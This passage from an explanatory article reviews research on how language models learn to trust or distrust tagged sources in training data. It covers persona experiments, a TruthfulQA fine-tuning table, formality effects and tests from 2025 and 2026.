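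A source's mistakes can also do more harm when the source is usually right. In a further experiment, the researchers varied how often definitions with the reliable tag were true and how often those with the unreliable tag were false. When both rates were 50%, the tag made no difference. When both were 95%, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted those false definitions and supported the true ones. A student may likewise learn to accept a good labeler's rare false beliefs.

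The effect also depended on word order, appearing only when the name came last in the definition, after the alias. This fits a known weakness of language models, which often fail to learn "B is A" from "A is B". Conditional training normally uses a suitable order, because the tag and the question both come before the answer.

Why this happens is still unclear. One proposal is that the first stage leaves the model in a state where learning a definition with the reliable tag also improves its answers to related questions. The researchers measured the direction of the training updates and found some support for this. In another test, classifiers could not predict from the model's activations which tag had accompanied an alias's definition, so the model probably wasn't looking up the tag when it answered. The difference seems to arise during training, so removing or changing the tag at test time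 may not undo it.

Here, as in the experiment with news sources, a source counts as reliable when it matches the rest of the data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings or conspiracy theories could therefore make a bad source look reliable, just as labeler D made A look perfect in the earlier example by sharing all of A's beliefs. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk data had a related limit, because "useful" data there meant repeated data.

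### Carrying a source's reliability to a new topic

The step about uncovered topics resembles an idea in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposes that a model groups sources with similar beliefs and styles into "personas", and uses a source's persona to predict what that source would say about something new.

They tested this in an artificial arithmetic where each operation had a true and a false meaning. For one operation, the true answer for 3 and 2 might be 5, by addition, and the false answer 1, by subtraction. Every training equation began with a source tag, a token identifying its source. Sources A, B and C used all four operations, while D, E, F and G never used the fourth. The researchers trained small models from scratch and tested how they answered the fourth operation when the equation was tagged with D,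 E, F or G.

In one version, A and B were nearly always truthful and C nearly always false. On the fourth operation, the models gave true answers for G, which had been truthful on the other three, and false answers for D, which had been false on them. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful on only two operations, with little overlap. The models showed no clear pattern and even gave false answers for G, copying the error that the source most similar to G made on the fourth operation.

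A tag's reliability can therefore extend to a new topic, but in this experiment it did so only through other consistently reliable sources. If labeler B never answered questions about astronomy, the student under tag B would probably answer like the labelers who most resemble B on other topics. If those labelers share a misconception about planets, the student may repeat it under tag B.

Joshi and colleagues chose the true meaning of each operation at random, so the equations didn't show which group of sources was truthful. The models learned which sources belonged to each of the two groups, but a user would still need verified answers to know which group to ask for. The models represented both answers whichever source's token came first, as with Alice and Bob.

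A second experiment used real questions. The researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on true answers from TruthfulQA, the test of common false beliefs. They then tested it on 164 other TruthfulQA questions and 83 BigBench questions about misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BigBench misconceptions, human judges |
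| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO (search questions) | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training on true answers about one set of myths made the model more truthful about unrelated ones, and training on false answers had the opposite effect. Training on ordinary question answering didn't help, so practice with the format alone can't explain the gain. Truthfulness also rose in whole categories left out of training, such as specialized subjects like law and health.

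Part of the gain may still be specific to TruthfulQA. Many of its questions contain a false assumption, and the researchers note that "no" is often the right answer. On BigBench, where a habit of answering "no" should help less, the gain from training on true answers was only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10. The fall after training on false answers was much larger. This may mean that a model learns that a misinformed source is generally unreliable more easily than it learns that a careful source is reliable, although one comparison with 83 questions is weak evidence.

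A source's style may also affect whether a student learns its claims. *Formality is Favored* (2024) trained models on invented biographies that gave conflicting details about the same person, with each version in its own style. As the title indicates, the models were more likely to adopt the details in formal text. If a misinformed labeler writes more formally than a careful one, the developer should test whether the student's answers change when both labelers' training answers have the same style.

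### Related tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have mostly tested models on claims whose sources are named in the prompt. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models responded more to a source's popularity than to its reliability. They also made better use of outside claims on subjects where they were already accurate, whereas a user with a difficult question needs the opposite. A student given meaningful source names may also favor famous sources in its training data, which arbitrary codes would avoid.

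Telling a model to ignore a source may not be enough either. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models two texts to summarize, one from a reliable source and one from an unreliable source, and told them to ignore the unreliable one. When the reliable text came from Reuters, the unreliable one still influenced 29% of GPT-4o's summaries and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, as graded by another model. Newer models may do better. Including a source's track record in the prompt might also help, since *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work in which models adjusted how much they trusted other agents based on those agents' past behavior.

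*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) studied a setup closer to tagging, varying the reliability of metadata during fine-tuning. Each training question came with a cue that marked one of the options. The cue marked the right option with a set probability and a random wrong one otherwise, but the answer the model trained on was always correct. The researchers measured how often the model followed the cue. They conclude, in the paper's subtitle, that reliable metadata can "silently control model behavior". On a set of math problems, the results were similar whether training could adjust few weights or many more.

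The experiment suggests an addition to the test procedure, although a cue that points to an answer is a stronger hint than a labeler's name. The developer can show the student a wrong suggested answer with and without a trusted labeler's tag, and count how often the student accepts it in each case. If the student accepts it more often with the tag, it is using the tag as a reason to stop checking.

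Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment for score tags, in which a scorer with a known quirk rates the training answers and the researchers count how often the student repeats the quirk at each requested score. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, compared sources with scores, but to select model-written financial text for further training. One rule used information about each passage's source and the other used a score from a separate model. The rules selected different passages, but the planned comparison found no stable difference in how much the resulting models deteriorated.

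Armstrong also measured how well a program could identify which model wrote a passage from the text alone. The program was right 98.7% of the time on the original text, 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a change of style. A developer who edits labelers' answers into a common style before training should therefore first record who wrote each answer, because the tests of source tags in this section may otherwise be impossible.
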